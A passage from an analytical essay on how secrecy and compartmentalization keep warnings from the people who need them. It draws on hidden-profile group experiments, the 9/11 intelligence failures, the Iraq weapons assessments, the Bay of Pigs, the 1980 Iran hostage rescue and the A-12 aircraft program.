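Another objection is that pooling adds noise. Real compartments hold thousands of irrelevant facts for each useful one, and someone who receives them all may notice less. Tausczik and Huang ran an online experiment in which discussion groups of 4 to 32 people tried to combine facts distributed among them. People in medium-sized groups performed best. Larger groups tended to share more facts, but the researchers suggest this came with a trade-off.

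The objection is right when the reader cannot tell useful signs from useless ones. Add five irrelevant signs to the example, each appearing 20% of the time whether or not there is a hazard. A reader who treats all ten alike and still acts on any four will stop 12% of safe programs, up from 0.7%. If she waits for six signs, false alarms fall to 0.6%, but she catches only 34% of real hazards instead of 74%. A reader who knows which five signs matter can ignore the others and keep the original rates. Pooled information therefore needs a reader with the right expertise. At Oak Ridge, a committee of chemists from every building could have compared notes without recognizing the danger, because none of them knew about slow neutrons.

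### Groups that are free to talk

Even people who are free to share information often fail to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which a group's combined facts favour one option but each member's initial facts favour another.

Stasser and Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked university students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths, four weaknesses and four neutral attributes. B and C each had four strengths, four weaknesses and eight neutral attributes. In some four-person groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and no two members read the same strengths. In one version, each member also read all of B's strengths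 but only one of B's weaknesses. The experimenters told everyone that other members might have information they lacked. They then collected the descriptions, and the groups discussed the candidates from memory.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Only 18% of the 38 other groups did, although the members of each group collectively had every fact they needed. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterward, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%.

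The experimenters also asked people what they remembered before and after talking. In the partly informed groups, discussion mainly strengthened members' memory of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read already. They learned little from one another about the winner's faults. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to make groups split between B and C search more widely, but these groups chose A no more often. All seven partly informed groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

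Part of the explanation is probability. Stasser and Titus argued that the more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Both effects make hazards harder to spot in a compartmented program, where most facts start out known to few people and the common belief is that the work is safe.

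Later research supports the basic finding. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, cite its finding that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed ones. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unshared information a group brought out, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. Bringing out more of the missing facts thus seems to matter more than spending a larger share of the meeting on them.

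Correlations cannot prove that sharing caused the better decisions, since more able groups might both share more and decide better. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern when three-person groups had to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

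Groups may fail even after sharing every fact. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half would, because people judge new facts by how well they fit the preference they already have. They also describe an experiment in which groups solved the problem 40% of the time if they exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% if they exchanged preferences first. A safety meeting may therefore be less likely to spot a hazard if it opens by asking everyone whether the program is on track.

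These experiments probably exaggerate how badly a real program would do. Researchers design the tasks so that the common facts mislead, which will not be true of every hazard. Most participants are strangers with little at stake. Some groups do much better than the 1985 ones. In the study by Sharika and colleagues, 23 of 44 groups picked the right candidate for a university post after the experimenters told them that only one was the most suitable. But experience does not remove the habit of favoring common facts. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, senior executives could look up information on job candidates for themselves and still mentioned common facts more than unique ones. Groups of AI models reproduce many of the same failures, according to *Consilience* (2026).

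Nicholson and colleagues report that making clear which group members know what has improved both the exchange of facts and the final decision. This remedy is hard to use in secret programs because their members may not even know which compartments exist.

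## Warnings that do not reach the people who need them: 9/11 and Iraq

The people in those experiments sat at one table and knew what they had to decide. But before September 11, 2001, American intelligence officers and FBI agents often did not know who else held information about the same suspects. Critics called this "stovepiping". In 2003 the word came up again in the argument over Iraq's weapons, with a different meaning.

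### Two meanings of stovepiping

In the older sense, information moves up one agency's channel and people elsewhere never see it. For example, a CIA officer in Asia reports to headquarters about a suspect, and an FBI agent looking for the same man never learns of the report.

The journalist Seymour Hersh used the word differently in "The Stovepipe", an article for *The New Yorker* in October 2003. The US government had long relied on professionals to assess reports from the field before politicians saw them. According to *Seymour Hersh on U.S. National Intelligence Estimates* (2003), a blog post about the article, Hersh suggested that the Bush administration had sent raw intelligence directly to a few like-minded officials, especially intelligence that supported its positions. Massing (2004), in *Now They Tell Us*, adds that Hersh described a new Pentagon unit, the Office of Special Plans,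 which searched for data to back the administration's claims about Iraq. Hersh did not think the President and his aides were consciously lying, but in a passage quoted by the Sun Journal he called what they did more systematic and potentially just as troublesome.

Sending reports to more people helps when an agency's closed channel keeps a true warning from those who could use it. But it may do harm when the warning is false and the new readers cannot judge what they are reading. The shortcut Hersh described can carry such a warning to leaders before any specialist has checked it.

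### Two hijackers whom the CIA had identified

In late 1999 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several suspected al-Qaeda members were about to travel to Malaysia. It told the CIA and the FBI. The CIA identified one of them as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a US visa. He and another traveller, Nawaf al-Hazmi, later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

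In January 2000, several FBI employees were working in the CIA's Bin Laden unit and could read its cables. One of them drafted a report to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. That afternoon a CIA officer added a note to hold the report for now, citing a deputy chief of the unit. About a week later the FBI employee asked whether he should drop the report or rewrite it. Investigators never found a reply, and nobody they interviewed remembered the draft. A few hours after adding the note, the same CIA officer wrote in an internal cable that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. Investigators could not confirm that they had, but any colleague who read the cable would have thought the FBI already knew.

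FBI staff in the unit could not pass on CIA information without permission, even over the telephone. Some of them had opened cables about Mihdhar's visa, but the agents who could have looked for him in the United States did not know about it. A CIA officer briefed two FBI supervisors on the trip to Malaysia, but his detailed record of the briefing does not mention the visa. To anyone who did not know about the visa, Mihdhar looked like a problem for the CIA to handle abroad.

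In March 2000 the CIA received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January. Several people in the Bin Laden unit opened it, but none acted on it, and secrecy rules do not explain why. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks, explains that the unit's desk officers did not follow a case from beginning to end as FBI agents did, and that the officer who had handled this one had moved on to other work. The CIA could also have put both men on the State Department's watchlist without showing the FBI any cables.

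Meanwhile, the two men were living in San Diego under their real names, and Hazmi's was in the telephone directory. For a time they rented a room from an FBI informant, whose handler later said he had heard only their first names and had not followed up.

By January 2001 the FBI was investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer attacked in Yemen. A source who worked with both the FBI and the CIA was 90% sure that a photograph from the Malaysian gathering showed Khallad, the man thought to have directed the bombing. This connected Mihdhar to a suspect the FBI badly wanted to find. But the FBI agent on the scene did not speak the source's languages, and his CIA colleague, a friend, usually did not translate. The agent relied on the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, which he thought were complete. The identification was only in an internal CIA cable that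 he could not see.

On June 11, 2001, FBI and CIA staff met in New York to discuss the *Cole* bombing. An FBI analyst showed the criminal investigators some of the Malaysian photographs, and they asked why the photographs had been taken and where the rest were. She had found intercepts linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the investigators knew from an earlier case. She did not share them because the intercept reports carried a warning not to show them to criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles but did not mention either. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, while the FBI analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa on June 13 and flew to New York on July 4.

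Poor preparation also spoiled the meeting. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information Prior to the September 11 Attacks* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005) found that the meeting had no agenda and that the FBI analyst had not asked the CIA basic questions about the photographs beforehand, although no rule prevented her from doing so.

### The wall

The warning on the intercepts came from what FBI staff called "the wall", a set of restrictions that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. Unlike need-to-know, the wall was mainly meant to keep surveillance lawful, but it also restricted who could see which information.

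A 1978 law lets a special court approve secret surveillance of foreign powers and their agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Other courts had ruled that the primary purpose of such surveillance must be to gather foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers therefore worried that if prosecutors seemed to be directing the surveillance, judges might throw out the evidence or refuse the next application. Rules issued in 1995 regulated contact between the FBI's intelligence investigators and prosecutors. Over time, the FBI also began separating its intelligence agents from those working on criminal cases.

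The restrictions known as the wall tightened in 2000, after the government admitted errors in about 100 applications to the court. The judges began to require everyone at the FBI who received the material to sign an acknowledgement of the restrictions. To avoid delaying its reports while it checked which ones drew on this surveillance, the National Security Agency put the same warning on every counterterrorism report it sent to the FBI. Agents in New York described the rules as a maze. The court had barred an FBI agent from appearing before it, and staff at headquarters feared that a mistake could ruin their careers.

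These fears limited the FBI's search for Mihdhar. On August 21 another FBI analyst in the Bin Laden unit, reviewing old cables in her free time, found the one about Hazmi's flight and saw at once why it mattered. The next day immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. An experienced agent from the *Cole* investigation asked to join the search. The analyst who had brought the photographs to New York replied that the wall kept him out and he had to destroy his copy of the request. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

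The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already approved sharing its information with the agent. The restrictions that stopped him were therefore stricter than the written rules. People have good reason to read complicated rules strictly when they can be penalized for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

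The search went instead to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The request was marked "routine", which gave him 30 days. On September 11 he was asking the Los Angeles office to check hotel records. The commission believed that a larger effort might have found the two men, though it would have needed luck as well as skill. If investigators had found the men, they could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

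### The Phoenix memo

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools to prepare for attacks on civil aviation. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were studying aviation in Arizona. Among other things, he recommended that FBI offices contact aviation schools and that headquarters ask other intelligence agencies for supporting information.

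Williams addressed the memo to six people at headquarters and two in New York. His office did not enter it into the FBI's computer system until July 27. The system notified only the person assigned to handle a document, so the other addressees would have had to search for their own names to find it. According to the inspector general, only three of the eight read it before the attacks.

One of the three worked in the headquarters unit for radical fundamentalism. She and a colleague in the FBI's Bin Laden unit agreed that the colleague would take over the memo, and she then closed the task in the system. The colleague, who wanted to do more research first, sent a copy to a specialist in a field office and described it briefly to her supervisor. She never returned to it because she was dealing with the *Cole* and reports of imminent attacks. The FBI had a separate division for broader analysis,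 but that division's only Bin Laden specialist had transferred to another unit in July.

The third reader, an agent on New York's Bin Laden squad, thought the theory was wrong. He considered the evidence linking Williams's main subject to Bin Laden weak, and he knew that many people from the Middle East trained at American flight schools. But Williams had started from people the FBI was already investigating, a much smaller group. By the test in the probability example, the agent's second point would have been a good one if Williams had simply counted foreign students.

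Overwork and the computer system were the main reasons the memo did not reach the people who needed it. The analysts also kept it from the other intelligence agencies because they thought it needed more work, and FBI practice left that decision to them. Secrecy rules allowed everyone who read the memo to see it and to send it further.

The memo was also a weaker warning than its later fame suggests. Williams marked it "routine" and expected a reply to take at least a couple of months. He was worried about people planting explosives or tampering with aircraft, not about suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission did not believe prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take its next case more seriously.

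### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

The next case began in Minneapolis on August 15. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, was paying for lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator although he knew little about flying and did not intend to become a commercial pilot. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected Moussaoui was planning a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop.

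An ordinary warrant required probable cause that Moussaoui had committed a crime, and headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. The wall made it risky even to ask the local prosecutor for one, because the request might have spoiled a later application to the special court. That court required evidence that Moussaoui was acting for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers did not think this was enough.

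In a fuller release of its review, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2006) agreed that probable cause was not clear. It said the FBI's failings included not reconsidering a criminal warrant, being too cautious about the special court, and distributing information about the threat poorly.

The FBI could have found the missing link between Moussaoui and al-Qaeda before the attacks. Ahmed Ressam, who had tried to bomb Los Angeles airport and was cooperating with the government, recognized Moussaoui as someone who had been in the Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only afterward. On September 13 British officials also reported that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp. The commission thought either fact would have ended the dispute over the warrant. An agent could have shown Ressam a photograph of Moussaoui in August without breaching any compartment.

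The headquarters unit that handled Moussaoui's case had first received the Phoenix memo barely two weeks before his arrest. Its chief was among the memo's addressees but had not seen it. The small unit therefore had two of the most suggestive pieces of evidence about pilots, but nobody there connected them.

News of the case reached higher levels at the CIA than at the FBI. George Tenet, the CIA's director, received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" on August 23. He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. There is no evidence that anyone told the FBI's acting director. FBI headquarters sent other agencies a summary that left out the agent's suspicion of a hijacking, and told its Minneapolis office not to give the agent's fuller report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety. The agent's supervisor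 sent him to the FAA's local office to fill the gaps in person, but the FAA appears to have taken no action.

### General warnings and individual cases

Senior officials were reading many alarming reports about al-Qaeda in the summer of 2001. CIA director George Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that "the system was blinking red". Secrecy limited how far these warnings spread. On July 5 the White House arranged a briefing for agencies responsible for borders, aviation and other domestic security. Attendees said they were told not to distribute what they heard, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but not alert their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could send out but never got one.

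The President's daily brief of August 6 described Bin Laden's wish to strike inside the United States. A version for a wider group of officials appeared the next day under the same title, but it omitted the references to hijackings and to the surveillance of buildings in New York. These wider versions usually contained less detail to protect sources and methods. The Attorney General and the FBI director were on the distribution list for the wider version, but not for the President's brief.

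Fuller briefings might not have helped much, because the reports contained little about when, where or how an attack would come. Most of them pointed to an attack overseas. The commission concluded that the plot fell between agencies that watched for threats abroad and agencies that waited for signs of terrorists already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. The people working on Mihdhar, Moussaoui and the Phoenix memo did not connect their cases with the warnings that had alarmed their leaders.

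### Iraq: a false danger that survived

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and, with some dissent, that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the war, inspectors found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a revived nuclear program. The Senate intelligence committee's report of July 2004 and the Silberman-Robb commission's report to the President of March 2005 examined what had gone wrong. Divided information, which had hidden a real danger in the Mihdhar case, helped to sustain belief in a nonexistent one in Iraq, because some of the people with reasons to doubt the evidence had little influence on those who relied on it.

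Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He said he had worked on mobile laboratories that made germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him but refused to let the Americans question him. It passed its reports to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred of them without vetting him. CIA analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible.

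The only American official known to have met Curveball before the war left with doubts about him. In 2002 a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Some of these concerns reached the analysts who relied on him, but the analysts disputed them. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003 without knowing how seriously some intelligence officers doubted them. The CIA withdrew the reports in 2004, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

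Protecting the source kept analysts from questioning him themselves. But compartmentalization does not explain why people who heard the doubts about him rejected them. They had come to see the technical detail in his reports as proof of his honesty, although a trained engineer could have invented it.

Another supposed witness to the mobile laboratories came through an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his original report, and analysts who found the report had no link to the warning. The report seemed to confirm Curveball's story independently. Analysts still used it in the main intelligence estimate of October 2002, and it was also included in Powell's speech.

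The dispute over aluminium tubes differed because the opposing experts knew of each other's views. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists, some of them from Oak Ridge, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. International inspectors had recorded in the 1990s that Iraq had made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and diameter. Army specialists on conventional weapons nevertheless told the CIA that rockets were an unlikely use.

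The CIA commissioned its own tests of the tubes without involving the Energy Department's experts. The Senate committee criticized the agency for this, and more generally for abusing its position by withholding information from other agencies. Secrecy rules did not require the CIA to exclude the experts, who held clearances and were already working on the same question. The October estimate recorded the experts' dissent and that of the State Department's intelligence bureau, but it gave the majority view that the tubes were for centrifuges. Going by the majority of agencies gave too little weight to the few people in government who had built such machines.

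Professional analysts assessed both Curveball's reports and the tubes through the regular process and got them wrong, so Hersh's kind of stovepiping does not explain either mistake. The Silberman-Robb commission blamed the agencies' collection and analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, so it could not settle whether raw reports had also reached them by other routes.

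### Noise, assumptions and priorities

Many scholars doubt that better sharing would have prevented such failures. In her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of signs of the Japanese attack ("signals") but could not pick them out of a mass of irrelevant or misleading ones ("noise"). Signals are usually obvious only in hindsight, when people already know what happened.

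Wohlstetter's argument fits the summer of 2001. Between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, the CIA's Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 formal reports, most of them to the FBI. One more report, about a visa, could easily have gone unread. But Wohlstetter also recognized that secrecy, as well as noise, had made the signals before Pearl Harbor harder to use. The United States was reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but it guarded this secret so closely that the commanders in Hawaii did not receive them.

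Analysts also missed connections within a single agency. In spring 2001 the CIA began studying a man called Mukhtar, who seemed to be planning terrorist attacks with a known al-Qaeda lieutenant. In June it reported that someone it took to be Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States for Bin Laden. On August 28 its Bin Laden unit received a cable identifying Mukhtar as Mohammed's nickname. Nobody connected these reports about the man who turned out to be the organizer of the September 11 attacks. The agency had given responsibility for Mohammed to a branch that tracked fugitives, so no unit had the job of analyzing new information about him.

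*Foresight — and Hindsight*, another part of the 9/11 Commission's report, suggests that such clues did not stand out because the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not worked out in advance what signs would precede an attack with hijacked aircraft. One obvious sign would have been a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets. Nobody had asked the agencies to watch for this, so the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest did not match anything on any list of warning signs. Drawing up such a list depends more on imagination and spare time than on access to secrets.

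The political scientist Amy Zegart blames the agencies' structure, culture and incentives. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 23 times the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and argued that both had failed to adapt after the Cold War. The FBI's own figures support her argument. In 2000 it had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism, and counterterrorism was the fourth priority of its office in San Diego, where Mihdhar and Hazmi were living. The inspector general likewise found that systemic problems had significantly affected all three cases.

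Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He said that leaders often ignore good warnings and that each reform creates new problems. More warnings, for example, bring more false alarms. His argument is a useful caution about reform in general, but it does not help to decide whether a particular rule does more harm than good.

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis blamed the Iraq failure mostly on analysts' assumptions. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, so analysts expected him to be hiding something and read ambiguous evidence that way. Jervis thought better methods would have made them less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. This seems right, since even the agencies that dissented about the tubes mostly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological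 weapons. Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence assessments on the Middle East at the time, argues that the administration had decided on war for reasons other than the intelligence. If so, exposing Curveball would have changed Powell's speech more than the decision to invade.

These explanations fit the Phoenix memo best, because its readers had the information but lacked the time or inclination to pursue it. They fit the Mihdhar case worst, because his visa was a specific fact about a named man. An FBI employee tried to send that fact to the right people and could not. Seventeen months later, investigators asked about Mihdhar at a meeting where someone knew the answer and did not give it. A rule about whose information it was, along with poor planning of the meeting, explains that person's silence, whereas noise does not. In the Moussaoui case, the wall made an already difficult decision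 about a warrant harder, but the agents also lacked evidence that they might have obtained by asking.

### "Need to share" and the reaction to it

Within weeks of the attacks, Congress loosened the legal basis of the wall between criminal and intelligence investigators. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required gathering foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of surveillance approved by the special court, and an appeals court upheld the change in 2002. The two groups could then work together much more freely.

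The 9/11 Commission's 2004 recommendations addressed more than the wall. The Commission called for replacing need-to-know with a culture of "need to share", arguing that nobody can know in advance who will need a piece of information. A law passed that December created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies work with one another's reports. In 2009 the director's office told agencies that they had a "responsibility to provide" information, so they would have to justify refusing to share it.

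The new sharing arrangements failed an early test on December 25, 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria about him, and other agencies had fragments of information about the plot. A White House review found that the analysts who needed this information had access to it but had not put it together. Sharing had not solved the problem Wohlstetter described, of separating relevant signals from noise.

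In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. A junior analyst in Baghdad could read diplomatic messages from around the world because the State Department had put them on a military network, partly to share more information after 2001. The department cut off that access after the leak. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to monitor their classified networks and set up programs to detect insiders who might leak.

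Edward Snowden's 2013 leak is weaker evidence against sharing, because he was a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, and administrators need wide technical access to keep computers running, whatever the policy on who may read the files. The agency responded by requiring two people for certain sensitive tasks and by tightening administrators' access. Such controls can make theft harder without hiding reports from the analysts who need them. Cutting the State Department's link, by contrast, also shut out military readers who had done nothing wrong.

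Official reviews since then have been mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk problems in 2005 and removed it in 2017 after finding enough progress. In 2023 it reported that all ten federal agencies it examined had identified possible threats before the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but some had not fully processed or shared what they knew. This was partly because staff at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had not consistently followed their own procedures for handling tips, many of which came from public social media posts.

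## Secret plans closed to expert reviewers

An agent wrote a warning in the Phoenix memo, but it did not reach the right people. Sometimes nobody writes a warning at all, because the people elsewhere in the organization who know enough to recognize a flaw in a secret plan have not been given access to the plan.

When a secret plan is closed to expert reviewers, the resulting failure is harder to prove than a lost warning, because the excluded experts leave no unanswered memo for investigators to find. Investigators have to estimate what those experts would have said, already knowing how the plan turned out.

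### The Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles whom the CIA had armed and trained landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. American intelligence had estimated his army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000, so the exiles' best hope was that many other Cubans would join them.

In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the CIA's inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), found that the agency had no evidence that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders. The planners' belief in an uprising owed much to a four-officer intelligence unit inside the section that was preparing the landing. The unit received reports from across the government, but its officers were working day and night on the invasion. Kirkpatrick thought that a senior analyst with no stake in the project should have interpreted the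 reports instead.

Security rules kept information from even some of the project's own staff. The head of its regular intelligence section could not enter the war room and had no clearance for photographic intelligence. In the final weeks, his section could not read the cables sent to the paramilitary section. Officers who ran agents into Cuba never saw the landing plan.

The project also excluded better-placed outside experts. Robert Amory, who headed the CIA's analysts, later said that nobody had consulted him, although he had made 26 assault landings in the Second World War. Roger Hilsman, who directed the State Department's intelligence bureau, heard about the plan and asked if his staff could study the chances of an uprising. By his account, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because the matter was too tightly held.

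These experts might have told the planners few new facts. According to Kirkpatrick, the latest studies by the CIA's own analysts already gave clear warning that the project needed a calm reappraisal. Other reports showed Castro's security forces arresting CIA agents and breaking up guerrilla groups. The planners could read these reports, but they had spent months trying to make the invasion happen. Most of the analysts knew the facts but not the plan, and one who knew both could have asked who was going to rise up against Castro.

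The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, did review the plan. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records that their chairman and the Secretary of Defense were skeptical in January and wanted it studied carefully. The Chiefs evaluated the plan favorably in early February, but they were assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where a beaten force could hide. In March the planners moved the landing to a coast backed by swamp, which offered little chance of escape. The Chiefs heard the final plan only orally, so their staffs could not examine it normally. They accepted the planners' word on the weakest part of the plan. They later said they had relied on the CIA's assurances that many insurgents would join, and had assumed that the exiles would take to the hills if they lost.

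Secrecy explains only some of the exclusions. The project's leaders largely ignored the CIA's three senior advisory staffs, and Kirkpatrick attributed this neglect partly to poor management and inexperience. The chief of operations for the clandestine service heard at least twice that the project was being dangerously mismanaged but declined to get involved. By spring there was also great pressure to go ahead, because the exiles were restless, Guatemala wanted them off its territory, and the rainy season was close. Kirkpatrick blamed the disaster mainly on the CIA's failure to give the project the organization, staff and leadership it needed.

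The Cuba Study Group (1961), which General Maxwell Taylor led for President Kennedy, examined the immediate causes. The exiles ran out of ammunition, largely because Castro's aircraft had knocked out two supply ships. Those aircraft had survived because Washington restricted the exiles' air strikes, mainly to hide the American role. This was secrecy toward the outside world rather than compartmentalization. But the group also found that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, without considering written operational plans.

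Richard Bissell, the CIA official who had directed the project, also stressed the air strikes. His reply to the inspector general, *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, put much of the blame on political decisions that left Castro in control of the air. If he was right, a sounder estimate of the uprising would not have saved the landing, though it might have persuaded Kennedy to cancel it. Kirkpatrick doubted that air strikes would have been enough. After the first raid, Castro had shown he could arrest tens of thousands of suspects almost at once.

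The secret was also poorly kept. American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months, often with some accuracy. Government experts on Cuba still could not see the plan for using the invasion force, even though they could read about the force in the press.

### The Iran hostage rescue

On April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue the Americans held hostage by militants in Tehran since November. They had to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night to a refueling site called Desert One, and at least six had to be able to continue from there. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure, another turned back, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. With only five usable helicopters, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter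 struck a transport plane and eight men died.

On the way, the helicopters had flown into two large areas of suspended dust. The pilots said nobody had told them this could happen. But the task force had held the relevant information since December, and the plan's weather annex included a table of how often such dust occurred, by place and month.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers under retired Admiral James Holloway, explains why the pilots did not know. Pilots normally talk directly to weather forecasters, but the task force had separated them for security. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, so the pilots could not question the forecasters and the forecasters got no feedback. Because the pilots planned to navigate by sight, wearing night-vision goggles, they would probably have asked a forecaster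 what might block their view.

Radio silence cut off other information during the flight. The helicopter pilot who turned back had lost several instruments and was about 25 minutes from clear air. The crew of the leading transport plane knew that the weather at Desert One was good, but nobody told him. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known. One more working helicopter would have let the mission proceed.

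The planners considered forming a small group of experienced consultants to review the plan as it developed. They decided against it to keep the number of people who knew as small as possible, and reviewed their own work instead. The Joint Chiefs received three briefings, but no independent critic had examined the plan beforehand, and the Chiefs didn't have the staff who would normally have helped them. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission.

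Secrecy was also a major reason that the whole force never rehearsed together. In mid-April, two transport planes and four helicopters practiced the refueling in the western United States. Desert One involved more aircraft, and their engine noise made it hard to communicate by voice or radio. Some helicopter pilots did not recognize the people giving them orders or know whether those people had the authority to do so.

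Secrecy also affected the choice of aircraft. The planners decided against sending a plane ahead to check the weather because another flight over the route might attract attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report found that, security aside, nothing had prevented them from launching 11 helicopters, but it acknowledged that this was much clearer in hindsight. The planners had checked their choice of eight against 18 months of failure records, which seemed to support it.

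Holloway's group called secrecy its most controversial issue. It concluded that slightly looser rules inside the task force could have helped without necessarily exposing the mission. It also blamed the improvised organization, since the Joint Chiefs had built the task force from scratch instead of using an existing plan. Because the force had to be ready at short notice, its training was split into a series of short programs. The group doubted that letting pilots and forecasters talk would have changed the outcome that night. An internal government memo published by the State Department said the report was too hard on some aspects of security, but agreed that secrecy had worsened most of the other ten major problems.

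The abandoned helicopter shows that useful knowledge can go unused even without secrecy. Its warning light indicated that a rotor blade might be cracked. But that model had flown more than 38,000 hours without a cracked blade of this kind, and the same warning had come on during training. Nobody had researched the warning for the crews. Holloway's group suggested that the staff of an established assault squadron might have done so.

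### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a planned stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it in 1988, and the Navy ran it as a special access program. It became overweight, late and far too expensive, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in January 1991 before any had flown. The hazard was to public money and the Navy's plans rather than to lives.

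Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's deputy general counsel, led an inquiry in 1990. He found that the contractors had seen costs and delays growing but had not told the Navy promptly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. A Pentagon analyst noticed a possible overrun about two years before the cancellation. The Navy's program manager nevertheless kept describing the aircraft as on track until after a major Pentagon review in 1990, and one report on the problems was filed and then overlooked.

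The trouble became public so late that it looked sudden. It ended the career of John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who resigned in December 1990 after the department's inspector general found that he had mishandled the overrun (Abba 2026, *The A-12 Cost Overrun*). Beach thought the reasons for the officials' behavior went well beyond one aircraft. He called pressure to be optimistic an "abiding cultural problem" and expected similar failures unless someone solved it.

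Air & Space Forces Magazine also lists excessive secrecy among the causes. Special access restrictions may have left the analyst with few colleagues who could confirm the overrun, and they limited outside scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service (1989) was already asking how effective oversight of such programs had been. But the analyst had enough access to find the problem, and so did the people who ignored it. Optimism and deference to superiors explain their inaction better than compartmentalization does.

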